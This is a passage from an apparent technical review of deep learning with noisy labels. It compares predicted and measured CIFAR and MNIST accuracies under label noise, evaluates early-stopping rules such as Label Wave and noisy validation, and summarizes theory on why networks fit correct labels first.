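This leaves out cases where the wrong neighbour happens to carry the right label, which would add less than half a point in the examples below. The share of correct labels must be calculated from the effective noise rate. At a nominal 50 percent with draws from all classes, that share is 55 percent on CIFAR-10 and 50.5 percent on CIFAR-100. The table compares the prediction with the last accuracies that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured.

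| Nominal noise rate | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-100, measured | CIFAR-100, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | – | 77.1% | – |
| 20% | 84.4% | 77.9% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| 40% | 67.9% | 60.8% | 49.8% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 58.5% | 52.3% | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 18.1% | 3.9% | 8.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the prediction is within 1.5 points of the measured accuracy at 20 and 50 percent noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 6 to 7 points higher than predicted at rates from 20 to 50 percent, probably because each class has 5,000 images, enough for the correctly labelled ones to outweigh some of the wrong labels nearby. At 80 and 90 percent on CIFAR-100, the network does worse than predicted, probably because the formula keeps $a_0$ fixed. At 80 percent noise, only about 104 of the 500 images in each class still have the right label,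 too few for the network to learn the class as well as it does from clean labels.

More recent runs also fit the formula. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without the usual restraints on overfitting, until it fitted all its labels. Its accuracy was 80.0 percent with clean labels and 67.4, 51.5, 34.5 and 20.0 percent at nominal noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The formula gives 65.6, 51.2, 36.8 and 22.4 percent for those four rates.

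A last accuracy that matches the prediction doesn't prove that the network memorized everything, because a network that memorized less but also learned less could get the same score. The memorized fraction is still the direct check. The prediction is more useful as a reference point, because a last accuracy well above it means that something limited the damage from the label noise.

None of these series includes symmetric noise at 10 percent. Nakkiran and colleagues tested 10 and 20 percent in their double-descent experiments, but didn't go as high as 50. If the network in the table memorized all the noise at a nominal 10 percent, its predicted accuracy would be about 86.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 69.5 percent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 prediction is probably too low, as it was at 20 percent. On CIFAR-10, the predicted gap between a network that the noise doesn't affect and one that memorizes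 all of it is only about 8.5 points, compared with about 43 points at 50 percent noise. Telling two networks apart at 10 percent therefore takes more seeds.

The closest measurement to 10 percent symmetric noise uses a different kind of noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels between similar CIFAR-10 classes, following DivideMix. If they used its usual map, which changes only five of the ten classes, a nominal 20 percent noise rate makes just 10 percent of all labels wrong. Accuracy at that rate was 86.1 percent, close to the 85.5 percent predicted for full memorization. At a nominal 40 percent, it was 76.9 percent, against a predicted 76.0. Symmetric noise left accuracy at 84.4 percent even with 18 percent of labels wrong, almost twice as many as at the nominal 20 percent rate. Correct labels are less able to outweigh wrong ones when all the wrong labels in a class name the same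 other class, so the 86.1 percent figure can't be used as an estimate of accuracy under 10 percent symmetric noise.

### If the test labels are noisy too

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, derived a different formula, which people sometimes apply to the wrong test set. They assume that a network with enough capacity reproduces the noise on new images. If 20 percent of the training cats carry a wrong label, the network gives 20 percent of new cats a wrong label, spread over the classes in the same proportions. They then score it against test labels that have the same noise. The prediction and the test label agree if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. For new labels drawn from the wrong classes, this gives

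$$a_{\text{noisy test}} = (1-\eta)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{K-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both labels stay unchanged. The chance that both change to one particular wrong class is $\left(\frac{\eta}{K-1}\right)^2$, and summing over the $K-1$ wrong classes gives the second term. As a check, the formula gives 10 percent at 90 percent noise on ten classes, where nothing is left to learn. It also follows from the linear relation between clean and noisy test scores in the previous section, if the clean score is $1-\eta$.

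For ten classes the values are:

| Noise rate | Full memorizer, clean test labels | Full memorizer, noisy test labels | Perfect classifier, noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 64.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 27.8% | 50% |

A network that has fully memorized its noisy training labels gets the same score on clean test labels as a perfect classifier gets on noisy ones. At 20 percent noise, both score 80 percent, so readers can't tell which result a paper is reporting unless it describes its test labels.

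To test the formula, Chen and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer ResNet on half of it and tested it on the other half. The results followed the curve, with some points slightly below it. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to small differences between the halves and to the errors a network makes even without noise. Those errors are larger on a harder data set. The assumption behind the formula implies a clean test accuracy of about 80 percent on CIFAR-100 at 20 percent noise, but Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 63.2 percent. The factor $a_0$ in the memorizer prediction corrects for these errors.

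*TrustNet* (2020) extends the analysis to other noise patterns. In general, the expected agreement for a class is the sum of the squared entries in its row of the transition matrix. For pair-flip noise that is $(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$, or 82, 68 and 50 percent at the three rates. Pair-flip noise therefore looks milder than symmetric noise on noisy test labels, although it lowers accuracy more on clean ones. The formulas are useful when no clean labels are available. A researcher can split the data, measure the agreement between the halves, and solve for the noise rate, as Chen and colleagues do in their method for finding mislabelled images.

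### What makes the fall steeper or shallower

Training choices can affect accuracy under label noise more than the data does. In *SemiNLL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a network with plain cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of clothing pictures, and got 90.8 percent accuracy at 20 percent symmetric noise and 61.8 percent at 80 percent. A small convolutional network that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained on the same data got 77.7 and 25.6 percent at the same nominal rates. The two studies' ways of drawing new labels differ too little to explain the 36-point gap at 80 percent noise, so the network and the training procedure must account for most of it, and accuracy under noise is hard to interpret without knowing both.

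**Architecture.** Networks that are more accurate with clean labels often lose more to noise. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's runs on CIFAR-10, a fully connected network scored 56.4 percent with clean labels, 48.6 percent at 20 percent noise and 19.7 percent at 80 percent. Their ResNet-18 started almost 24 points higher and finished at 20.0 percent, practically level with it. In the runs of Li, Zhang and colleagues, the order even reversed:

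| Nominal noise rate, CIFAR-10 | Fully connected, 4 layers | Convolutional, 9 layers | PreAct ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.8% | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

One explanation for a network's robustness to label noise is how well its architecture suits the task compared with the noise. An architecture suits a function if each of its parts can learn one piece of that function from few examples. To test this, researchers built CIFAR-Easy, a dataset in which an image's class depends only on the position of one pink pixel. Fully connected networks learn that rule from far fewer examples than convolutional ones do. With clean labels and enough examples, both reach 100 percent accuracy, but at 80 percent symmetric noise the fully connected network scored 97.6 percent and the convolutional one 10.2 percent,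 which is about chance. An architecture's robustness therefore depends on the task.

Double descent affects comparisons across both network width and training length. At 10 to 20 percent label noise, where Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error on CIFAR-10, an experimenter who compares two widths could conclude that size helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on where the networks fall relative to the peak. Test error can also rise and fall again within one long run, so "last accuracy" can differ considerably between 300 and 4,000 epochs.

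Augmenting the training images with random crops and flips makes wrong labels harder to fit. Chen and colleagues explain that a network must form many small regions to fit mislabelled images, and that a shifted copy of an image easily lands outside its region. With this augmentation and 70 percent symmetric noise, their ResNet-110 reached a training accuracy of 58 percent. If it fitted every correct label, it had memorized 40 percent of the wrong ones. Its mistakes on new images still closely followed the noise matrix, as they would if it had memorized every label. Ordinary augmentation can therefore reduce how many wrong labels a network memorizes without protecting test accuracy much.

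Mixup goes further by training the network on blends of two images and the same blend of their labels. In the DivideMix comparison, mixup raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at the end of training from 82.7 to 92.3 percent with 20 percent label noise, and from 57.9 to 77.6 percent with 50 percent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 50 percent noise, accuracy rose from 37.3 to 46.6 percent. To measure what wrong labels do to a network, an experimenter should leave mixup out, or at least use it in every run being compared.

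Having more classes should help because it spreads symmetric noise more thinly, but CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. At a nominal 50 percent noise, each CIFAR-100 class keeps about 250 correct labels, while each CIFAR-10 class keeps about 2,750. The ResNet in the comparison above kept 52 percent of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 62 percent on CIFAR-10. Part of that difference arises because the random draw of labels leaves slightly more of them correct with ten classes. The data sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

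Accuracy can also fall sharply on an easy data set. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues got 86.2 percent accuracy at 20 percent noise and 50.4 percent at 60 percent noise. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of classes but harder pictures, accuracy fell less, from 90.8 to 77.3 percent.

The amount of training data also affects how far accuracy falls. Rolnick and colleagues, whose MNIST networks still learned with 100 random labels for every correct one, describe noise as shrinking the effective batch size, because the gradients from randomly labelled images largely cancel. A larger data set can make up for that, but not always. Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of network sizes for which training on several times as many noisy images brought no improvement, because the larger set moved those networks closer to the interpolation threshold.

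### Inner layers can classify better than the output

A network whose output has fallen to 20 percent accuracy may still be able to tell the classes apart. Ketha and Ramaswamy test this by building another classifier from each layer's outputs. They pass all the training images through the trained network and group a layer's outputs by the given labels, including the wrong ones. For each group, they find the subspace that captures 99 percent of the variation. They then assign a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's output at that layer. The procedure does not change the network's weights or use clean training labels.

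The table gives the results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results with the images grouped by true class instead, again without retraining the network.

| Nominal noise rate | Network's own output | Best layer, labels as given | Best layer, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| 60% | 34.5% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |

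With true labels, accuracy hardly falls as the noise grows. At 80 percent noise, the network had fitted every label and its output was correct a fifth of the time, but its layers still separated the classes well enough to allow 65.8 percent accuracy. At 20 percent noise, accuracy could not be improved without true labels, the only such case among the networks and data sets tested.

These gains are somewhat inflated, because Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer by its test accuracy. A more basic problem is that when they applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random weights, it also usually beat the trained network's own output at noise rates above 20 percent. Some of the gain must therefore come from the classifier, which averages out much of the noise by pooling thousands of labels per class. Trained layers still did better than random ones in most cases, and with true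 labels at least one trained layer did so in every network. That supports the claim that training on noisy labels builds useful features, but the table overstates how much of the accuracy is due to training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 2020 when they used a small set of clean labels to train a linear classifier on top of the network's inner layers. Their clearest case is CIFAR-10 with a nominal 80 percent of labels flipped between similar classes. A ResNet trained with DivideMix scored 56.2 percent, while the linear classifier reached 88.7 percent with ten clean labels per class. With this much flipping, most deer carry the label "horse", so the network can learn to recognize deer but still label them "horse", and a few clean labels are enough to correct this.

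A network can also learn features that work well on new images while memorizing wrong labels for its training images. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the best layer of each network to relabel the network's training set. In their fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent noise, that layer was almost 10 points more accurate on test images than the network's output, yet it corrected fewer than 3 percent of the wrong training labels.

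## Deciding when to stop training

On CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise, the DivideMix baseline was 21.5 points more accurate at its best epoch than at the end of training. Early stopping is meant to prevent this drop by ending training before the network fits the wrong labels. The experimenter has to choose the epoch without using labels that a real user wouldn't have. Some recent results suggest that certain networks don't need early stopping.

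### One run from start to finish

Baygorrea and Gomes trained a fully connected network with 669,706 weights on MNIST and logged every epoch. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and kept its learning rate constant. (The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.) When they replaced a label, they chose the new one only from the wrong classes.

By epoch 5 the network had learned the digits but had not yet fitted most of the wrong labels. At 20 percent noise, it assigned 96.3 percent of the mislabelled images to their true class. Its accuracy on the training labels as given was 79.0 percent, close to the 80 percent of labels that were correct. It still assigned 93.8 percent of the mislabelled images to their true class at 60 percent noise, and 82.8 percent at 80 percent noise.

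The delay described earlier at 40 percent noise appeared at every noise rate from 20 to 80 percent. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, but the memorized fraction did not reach 10 percent until epochs 10 to 12. An experimenter who waits for obvious memorization before stopping will therefore train past the epoch with the highest test accuracy.

During training, the network's prediction for a mislabelled image can pass through a third class on its way from the true class to the wrong label. At 80 percent noise, the network put 36 percent of the mislabelled images in some third class around epoch 16, but only 3 percent by the end of training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, saw a similar unsettled period in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise. Predictions on the training images grew steadier until test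 accuracy peaked, then became erratic, then settled again as the network memorized individual labels. The wrong labels also disrupted predictions on correctly labelled images, and during the erratic period the network misclassified more than half of those images for eight epochs in a row.

Many training recipes also cut the learning rate partway through. The usual explanation of the effect is that large steps keep undoing what the network has fitted to individual odd images, while small steps let those fits accumulate. The MNIST runs partly support this. With a constant learning rate, no Adam run with noisy labels reached interpolation in 200 epochs. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly towards zero, the Adam runs at 20, 40 and 60 percent noise did. But plain SGD with momentum reached interpolation in every run at a constant rate, so lowering the rate isn't necessary for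 interpolation.

Lowering the learning rate also made little difference to how much accuracy was lost after the best epoch. Averaged over noise rates from 20 to 80 percent, final accuracy was 40.3 points below the best epoch with constant-rate Adam and 38.3 points below it with the cosine schedule. In these runs, memorization was nearly complete by the time the learning rate was low. With a schedule that keeps the rate high for a hundred epochs and then divides it by ten, much more of the memorization could happen after the drop, so it is worth saving a copy of the network just before the drop.

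### Why gradient descent fits the correct labels first

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that this order must occur in a simplified setting. The proof formalizes the earlier idea that similar images push the weights in the same direction, while mislabelled ones push them in scattered directions.

Let $f$ be the list of the network's predictions on the training images, $y$ the labels as given and $\tilde y$ the true labels. The remaining error splits into two parts:

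$$y - f = (\tilde y - f) + (y - \tilde y)$$

The first bracket is what the network still has to learn about the true classes, and the second is the label noise. Now let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table with one row per image that records how the prediction for that image responds to a small change in each weight. Its singular values measure how strongly the weights can move the predictions in particular patterns, such as "all cats up together" or "this cat up, that cat down". Under squared loss with step size $h$, and as long as $J$ changes little, the error in a pattern with singular value $s$ shrinks like this:

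$$\text{error after } t \text{ steps} \approx (1 - h s^2)^t \times \text{initial error}$$

If $hs^2$ is 0.1 for a pattern, half of the error in that pattern is gone after about 7 steps. For a pattern with a singular value ten times smaller, $hs^2$ is 0.001 and the same progress takes about 693 steps. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak show that the true-class part of the error lies in the patterns with large singular values, while the noise lies mostly in the patterns with small ones. There is therefore a period between the two time scales when the network has learned the classes but hardly any of the noise.

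The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The inputs form tight clusters, and all the images in a cluster belong to one class.
- No cluster has more than a share $\rho$ of its labels wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide enough, and a smooth activation function. Only the hidden layer's weights are trained.
- Each class is a number between −1 and 1, neighbouring classes are at least $g$ apart, and $\rho \le g/8$.

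Under these conditions, a network that stops after a suitable number of steps gives every training image its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

The last condition is needed because some of the noise gets into the fast patterns. If a share $\rho$ of a cluster's labels is wrong, the cluster's average label shifts by up to $2\rho$, and the network learns that average early. The average stays nearest to the true class as long as $2\rho < g/2$, and the theorem adds a further factor of two as a margin. With two classes at −1 and 1, the theorem covers up to 25 percent wrong labels. With ten evenly spaced classes, $g$ is 2/9 and the limit is 2.8 percent, below the lowest noise rate in an ordinary CIFAR-10 test. The limit is this low largely because the classes are placed on a line, which nobody does in practice. But it means the theorem explains the order of learning without guaranteeing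 it at noise rates of 10, 20 or 50 percent.

A second theorem bounds how far the weights must move for the network to give two nearly identical inputs different labels. Because the network has to magnify a tiny difference, this distance is at least proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the gap between the inputs. Early stopping rules out such solutions by keeping the weights close to where they started.

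To test this on real networks, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak computed the Jacobian of a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, as the argument requires. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 and stopped training early. With 30 percent of the labels randomly corrupted, the losses of images with clean and corrupted labels formed two nearly separate groups, but at 50 percent the groups overlapped. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, early stopping kept accuracy on the true training labels near 100 percent even at 50 percent corruption.

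The theorems show that stopping early is enough to get the true classes right and that the weights must move far from their initial values to fit the noise, but they don't show that test accuracy must fall once the network has fit it.

### Using validation labels

The simplest rule is to hold out some images, measure accuracy on them after every epoch and keep the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy. This works as well as it does without noise if the held-out labels are clean, but a user with a naturally noisy data set usually has only noisy labels.

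Noisy validation labels are often good enough for deciding when to stop. Under symmetric noise, expected accuracy on noisy labels rises linearly with true accuracy (see the formula in the section on choosing noise), so both should peak at the same epoch. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a classifier that maximizes accuracy on the noisy distribution approaches the best classifier for the true labels, and that a fairly small noisy validation set estimates that accuracy well. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proposes stopping when accuracy on noisy held-out labels begins to decline, a rule that also worked under asymmetric noise.

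That is a little surprising for pair-flip noise, where a mistake in the direction of the flip can count as correct. At 40 percent pair-flip noise, a perfect classifier scores 60 percent on noisy validation labels and a complete memorizer scores 52 percent. The memorizer's score is only 8 points lower, although its true accuracy is 40 points lower. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, its score would be about 22 points lower. Noisy validation accuracy is therefore a weaker signal under pair-flip noise, but it still falls when the network gets worse, at least when the network ends up memorizing everything.

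Validation also uses up training images. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, both with 40 percent symmetric noise and plain cross-entropy, and held out different shares of the training set:

| Images held out to choose the epoch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 77.4% | 43.7% |
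| None (their own rule, Label Wave) | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| None (best epoch on the test set) | 81.8% | 51.1% |

Holding out 5 percent of the images lowered the score on each data set by about 1.4 points compared with the best epoch of a full run. An experimenter could recover some of that loss by using the held-out images to find the stopping epoch and then retraining on all the images for the same number of epochs, which would take roughly twice as much computation.

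### Why the best test epoch flatters a method

The last row of the table picks the epoch using clean test labels, so it gives a ceiling for the other rules but can't be used as a stopping rule in practice. Papers often report this ceiling as a method's accuracy, under the name "best", but it is too high for two reasons.

Choosing the epoch with the highest test accuracy inflates the result partly through luck. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of 0.4 points. If a run has dozens of nearly equal epochs, the highest score is likely to come from one that happened to suit that test set. Baygorrea and Gomes measured accuracy on 5,000 MNIST test images, and even at zero noise, where nothing was going wrong late in training, the final epoch was 0.2 points below the best one. The inflation grows with the number of epochs evaluated and with how much accuracy fluctuates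 between them, so it favours unstable methods.

Choosing the epoch with the highest test accuracy removes the hardest part of the task, which is to avoid memorizing the noise. This choice raises the reported accuracy of the DivideMix baseline by up to 21.5 points at 50 percent noise, but a network that never memorized the noise would gain almost nothing from it. Two networks could therefore have the same "best" accuracy even though one needs perfectly timed stopping and the other would do well whenever the run ended. A fair comparison requires a stopping rule fixed in advance, with the epoch chosen on one set of images and accuracy measured on another.

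### Stopping without validation data

Label Wave, the rule that Yuan and colleagues proposed, uses the unsettled period described above. After each epoch $t$, the experimenter counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, and averages that count over the last $k$ epochs:

$$PC_t = \#\{i : \hat y_i^{\,t} \ne \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\}, \qquad PC'_t = \frac{PC_t + PC_{t-1} + \dots + PC_{t-k+1}}{k}$$

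Here $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the predicted class of image $i$ after epoch $t$. The count falls while the network learns the shared patterns and rises when it starts to fit the wrong labels. The rule picks the first minimum of the averaged count. To avoid reacting to a brief fluctuation, training continues for a few more epochs (the patience) and stops if the count hasn't fallen below that minimum. The rule doesn't use the true labels, and it keeps every image in the training set.

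On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, Label Wave's epoch was 0.54 points less accurate than the best test epoch at 10 percent noise, 0.65 points at 20 percent and 0.28 points at 50 percent. The shortfall stayed below one point across seven architectures, several optimizers and batch sizes, and noise that depended on the content of the image. (Two entries in the published table give Label Wave a higher accuracy than the best epoch of the run, which is impossible. The numbers were probably swapped.)

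Yuan and colleagues say that the rule doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, or when training strongly restrains overfitting, because the predictions may never become unsettled. They add that early stopping may not be needed in those cases. But the experimenter doesn't always know beforehand that one of them applies.

A sudden cut in the learning rate could also make the count of changed predictions misleading. Smaller steps change fewer predictions, so the count would drop at the cut regardless of what the network was learning. Yuan and colleagues kept the rate fixed in their basic set-up, so their main experiments didn't test this.

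### Which rules held at low and high noise

The MNIST study gives the most useful comparison, because Baygorrea and Gomes applied all the rules to the same runs, with ten seeds at each noise rate. They used one half of the test set for noisy validation labels and the other half to measure how many points of clean accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch on that half.

| Stopping rule | 0% noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
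|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of mean complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no averaging | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
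| Label Wave, 3-epoch average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off, which is common with clean data, was nearly as bad as never stopping, because the loss keeps falling as long as the network has wrong labels left to fit.

Baygorrea and Gomes set out to test mean complexity as a stopping rule. The complexity of a prediction is its uncertainty multiplied by its distance from a uniform guess. It is zero when the network guesses uniformly or is certain, so its average over the training set peaks when confidence is intermediate. At 20 and 40 percent noise, the network reaches that stage around epochs 4 to 6, before it memorizes anything. At 60 and 80 percent, it stays unsure until it starts memorizing, and the peak comes at about epochs 20 and 32, respectively. The rule passed the test they fixed in advance, but only because that test compared it with the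 rules in the first two rows of the table. They acknowledge this, and added the stronger rules afterwards.

Noisy validation worked well until label noise reached 80 percent. At that rate the true class leads each wrong label by only 11 points, so a one-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to 0.11 points on the noisy labels, while a score on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Even so, noisy validation lost only 3.8 points of accuracy, because successive epochs are scored on the same images and much of the sampling error cancels. Label Wave's weakness was its averaging. Every two extra epochs of averaging delayed the stop by about one epoch, and at 80 percent noise, accuracy drops so fast after its peak that a five-epoch average lost 5.6 points.

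The ranking stayed much the same when the data set, optimizer or noise changed. On MNIST with pair-flip noise at rates from 10 to 40 percent, stopping by 1,000 noisy validation images lost 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.9 for Label Wave and 4.7 for the complexity peak. On Fashion-MNIST with pair-flip noise, the losses were 2.0, 1.7 and 4.0. Label Wave also lost only 0.3 points with the cosine schedule, although it stops before the learning rate has changed much. All of these results come from one small, fully connected network, and the study does not cover symmetric noise at 10 or 50 percent.

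The "information budget" of the title measures memorization itself. Baygorrea and Gomes ask how much a prediction reveals about the *given* label once the true class is known, as a share of the most it could reveal:

$$\text{memorization information} = 1 - \frac{H(G \mid T, P)}{H(G \mid T)}$$

$G$ is the given label, $T$ the true class and $P$ the prediction. $H(G \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the given label when only the true class is known, and $H(G \mid T, P)$ is the uncertainty left when the prediction is known too. If the network has memorized nothing, the entropy measure is zero in expectation, whereas the memorized fraction can be above zero by chance. This matters under pair-flip noise. At 40 percent noise, the memorized fraction was already 21 percent after one epoch, but 19 points of that were chance, because the network was confusing neighbouring classes whether or not an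 image was mislabelled. An experimenter who used a memorized fraction of 10 percent as the signal to stop would have stopped almost at once. In most runs, however, the entropy measure added little to the training accuracies, and correcting the memorized fraction for chance fixed most of the problem. Both measures require the true labels, which a real user doesn't have, so neither can serve as a stopping rule in practice.

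### Large, deep networks that hardly benefit

All these rules assume a decline to avoid. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found networks with almost no decline in the experiment with randomly labelled automobiles described in the first section. They trained on 2,800 images of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of automobiles, and tested on 1,000 new images each of cats and dogs.

They compared six kinds of network, from one with fixed random features to wide residual networks (ResNets), at about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image. They trained the networks with trainable features for 1,500 epochs with squared loss and a constant learning rate, without augmentation or weight decay. They averaged about 30 seeds per curve, but every seed used the same images and random labels. The networks with fixed features and the small and shallow ones got worse late in training, while the larger, deeper ones stayed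 close to their best accuracy.

One could suspect the unusual training recipe, so they varied it:

- **A standard recipe.** Five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each, trained with cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that rose for five epochs and then decayed until epoch 400. Most ran on to epoch 2,000. Test error levelled off and stayed level after the networks had fitted every random label.
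- **Other optimizers.** Half the learning rate, a batch size of 1,024 in place of 128, SGD without momentum, and Adam. The large, deep networks kept a smaller gap between best and final error throughout.
- **Other amounts of data and noise.** A ResNet with between 1,536 and 9,216 training images, and with random labels on 0 to 80 percent of them. Every condition with random labels ended with all of them fitted and test error near its lowest value.
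- **Random labels on cats and dogs.** 1,400 further cats and dogs took the place of the automobiles. The deeper networks again did best after fitting everything, though with squared loss some kept a visible gap.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot the gaps at different noise fractions without printing their values, so the comparison can't be more exact than "near its lowest". More random labels made the networks worse overall, partly because fewer correct examples remained in a training set of fixed size, but they didn't make performance decline late in training. "Fitted" here means that the network puts an image in the class it was labeled with. The training loss was still above zero and falling.

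### A model in which the boundary is exact

Earlier theoretical work on shallow networks had found that continuing to train them until they fit the training data exactly makes them worse, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová looked for a solvable case in which it doesn't. They used a kernel method, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to each training input. The similarity measure, or kernel, is fixed in advance, so the method learns no features.

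In their model, an input is a random point on a high-dimensional sphere. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follows a linear rule: +1 on one side of a plane and −1 on the other. The remaining share $\varepsilon$ comes from coin flips. When the number of inputs $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ are both large, the table of similarities between training inputs reduces to two parts that matter:

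$$K \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d} + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

$X$ holds the inputs, one per row. The linear part compares inputs direction by direction and can learn the shared rule. In the other part, $I$ is the identity matrix, which makes each training input similar only to itself. This part lets the method memorize, because it can fit one training label without changing its predictions elsewhere.

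Whether stopping early helps depends on the ratio of the memorizing part to the linear part, $b = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$. It helps when

$$b < \frac{1-a^2}{a^2}, \qquad a^2 = (1-\varepsilon)^2\,\frac{2}{\pi}$$

and otherwise test error keeps falling until interpolation. The quantity $a^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that a linear function can explain, and $1-a^2$ is the rest, so the boundary is a ratio of noise to signal.

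That ratio is also the ideal penalty size in ridge regression, which restrains a linear model by penalizing large coefficients. The memorizing part of the kernel restrains predictions on new inputs just as a penalty of size $b$ would. If $b$ is below the ratio, the noisy labels influence those predictions too much, and stopping early makes up some of the missing restraint. If $b$ equals the ratio, the fully trained method fits every label and is also more accurate than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. If $b$ is above the ratio, accuracy still doesn't decline late in training, but the method is too restrained and a different kernel would do better, so the absence of a late decline doesn't prove that the result is good.

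Half of the coin-flip labels come out right, so the share of wrong labels is only $\varepsilon/2$:

| Random labels, $\varepsilon$ | Wrong labels | $a^2$ | Stopping early helps if $b$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.516 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.407 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.159 | 5.28 |

More noise raises the boundary, so early stopping helps a wider range of kernels. The amount of training data doesn't affect the boundary. Even as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the boundary falls only to 0.57 because a linear function can't match labels of exactly +1 and −1, and the mismatch behaves like noise.

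Stopping early can help only slightly. For a kernel with $b = 1.89$, it begins to help when $\varepsilon$ passes 0.263. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped the gain for this kernel, starting from zero, and marked contours from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. With other kernels and starting points, training to the end lost a good deal more. When they tried a standard kernel on their images of cats, dogs and automobiles, performance declined late in training at some settings and declined little or not at all at others.

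The model is proof that fitting random labels needn't hurt. It doesn't explain why deep networks behave this way, because they learn their features, which the kernel method can't do. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave that question open.

### Why CIFAR-10 can still lose 21.5 points

They also hypothesize that in image classification, large, deep networks with competitive test performance gain nothing from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. The DivideMix baseline is hard to reconcile with this, because it was also a deep network and its accuracy fell sharply after its best epoch. The ResNet-18 that Yuan and colleagues trained at 40 percent noise also declined after its peak.

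Size doesn't explain the difference. The baseline's PreAct ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or about 220 per training image, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw little decline in deep networks with either 100 or about 450 weights per image. The training recipe is also an unlikely cause, since their results held with cross-entropy, augmentation and a decaying learning rate. Training length could matter in principle, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can rise and later recover within a long run. But test error did not rise substantially in the large networks trained on cats and dogs.

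The position of the wrong labels looks more important. In the main experiment, only automobiles have random labels. Suppose a network treats a new image like the training images it most resembles, as in the earlier calculation for a complete memorizer. New cats resemble training cats, which are all labelled correctly, so memorizing the automobiles' labels would not reduce accuracy on new cats. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, some of the training cats that a new cat resembles have wrong labels.

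The control with random labels on cats and dogs removes this difference, but at a low noise rate. A fifth of the labels were random, so about a tenth were wrong. If a network with 85 percent accuracy on clean labels memorized all the wrong labels in the way just described, its accuracy would drop to about 78 percent. The deep networks seem to have lost less than that, which is a real result. But the DivideMix baseline lost only 4.1 points after its best epoch when 18 percent of its labels were wrong. The large gap appeared at a nominal noise rate of 50 percent, with 45 percent of labels wrong, and in the runs with up to 80 percent random labels, all the random labels were on automobiles.

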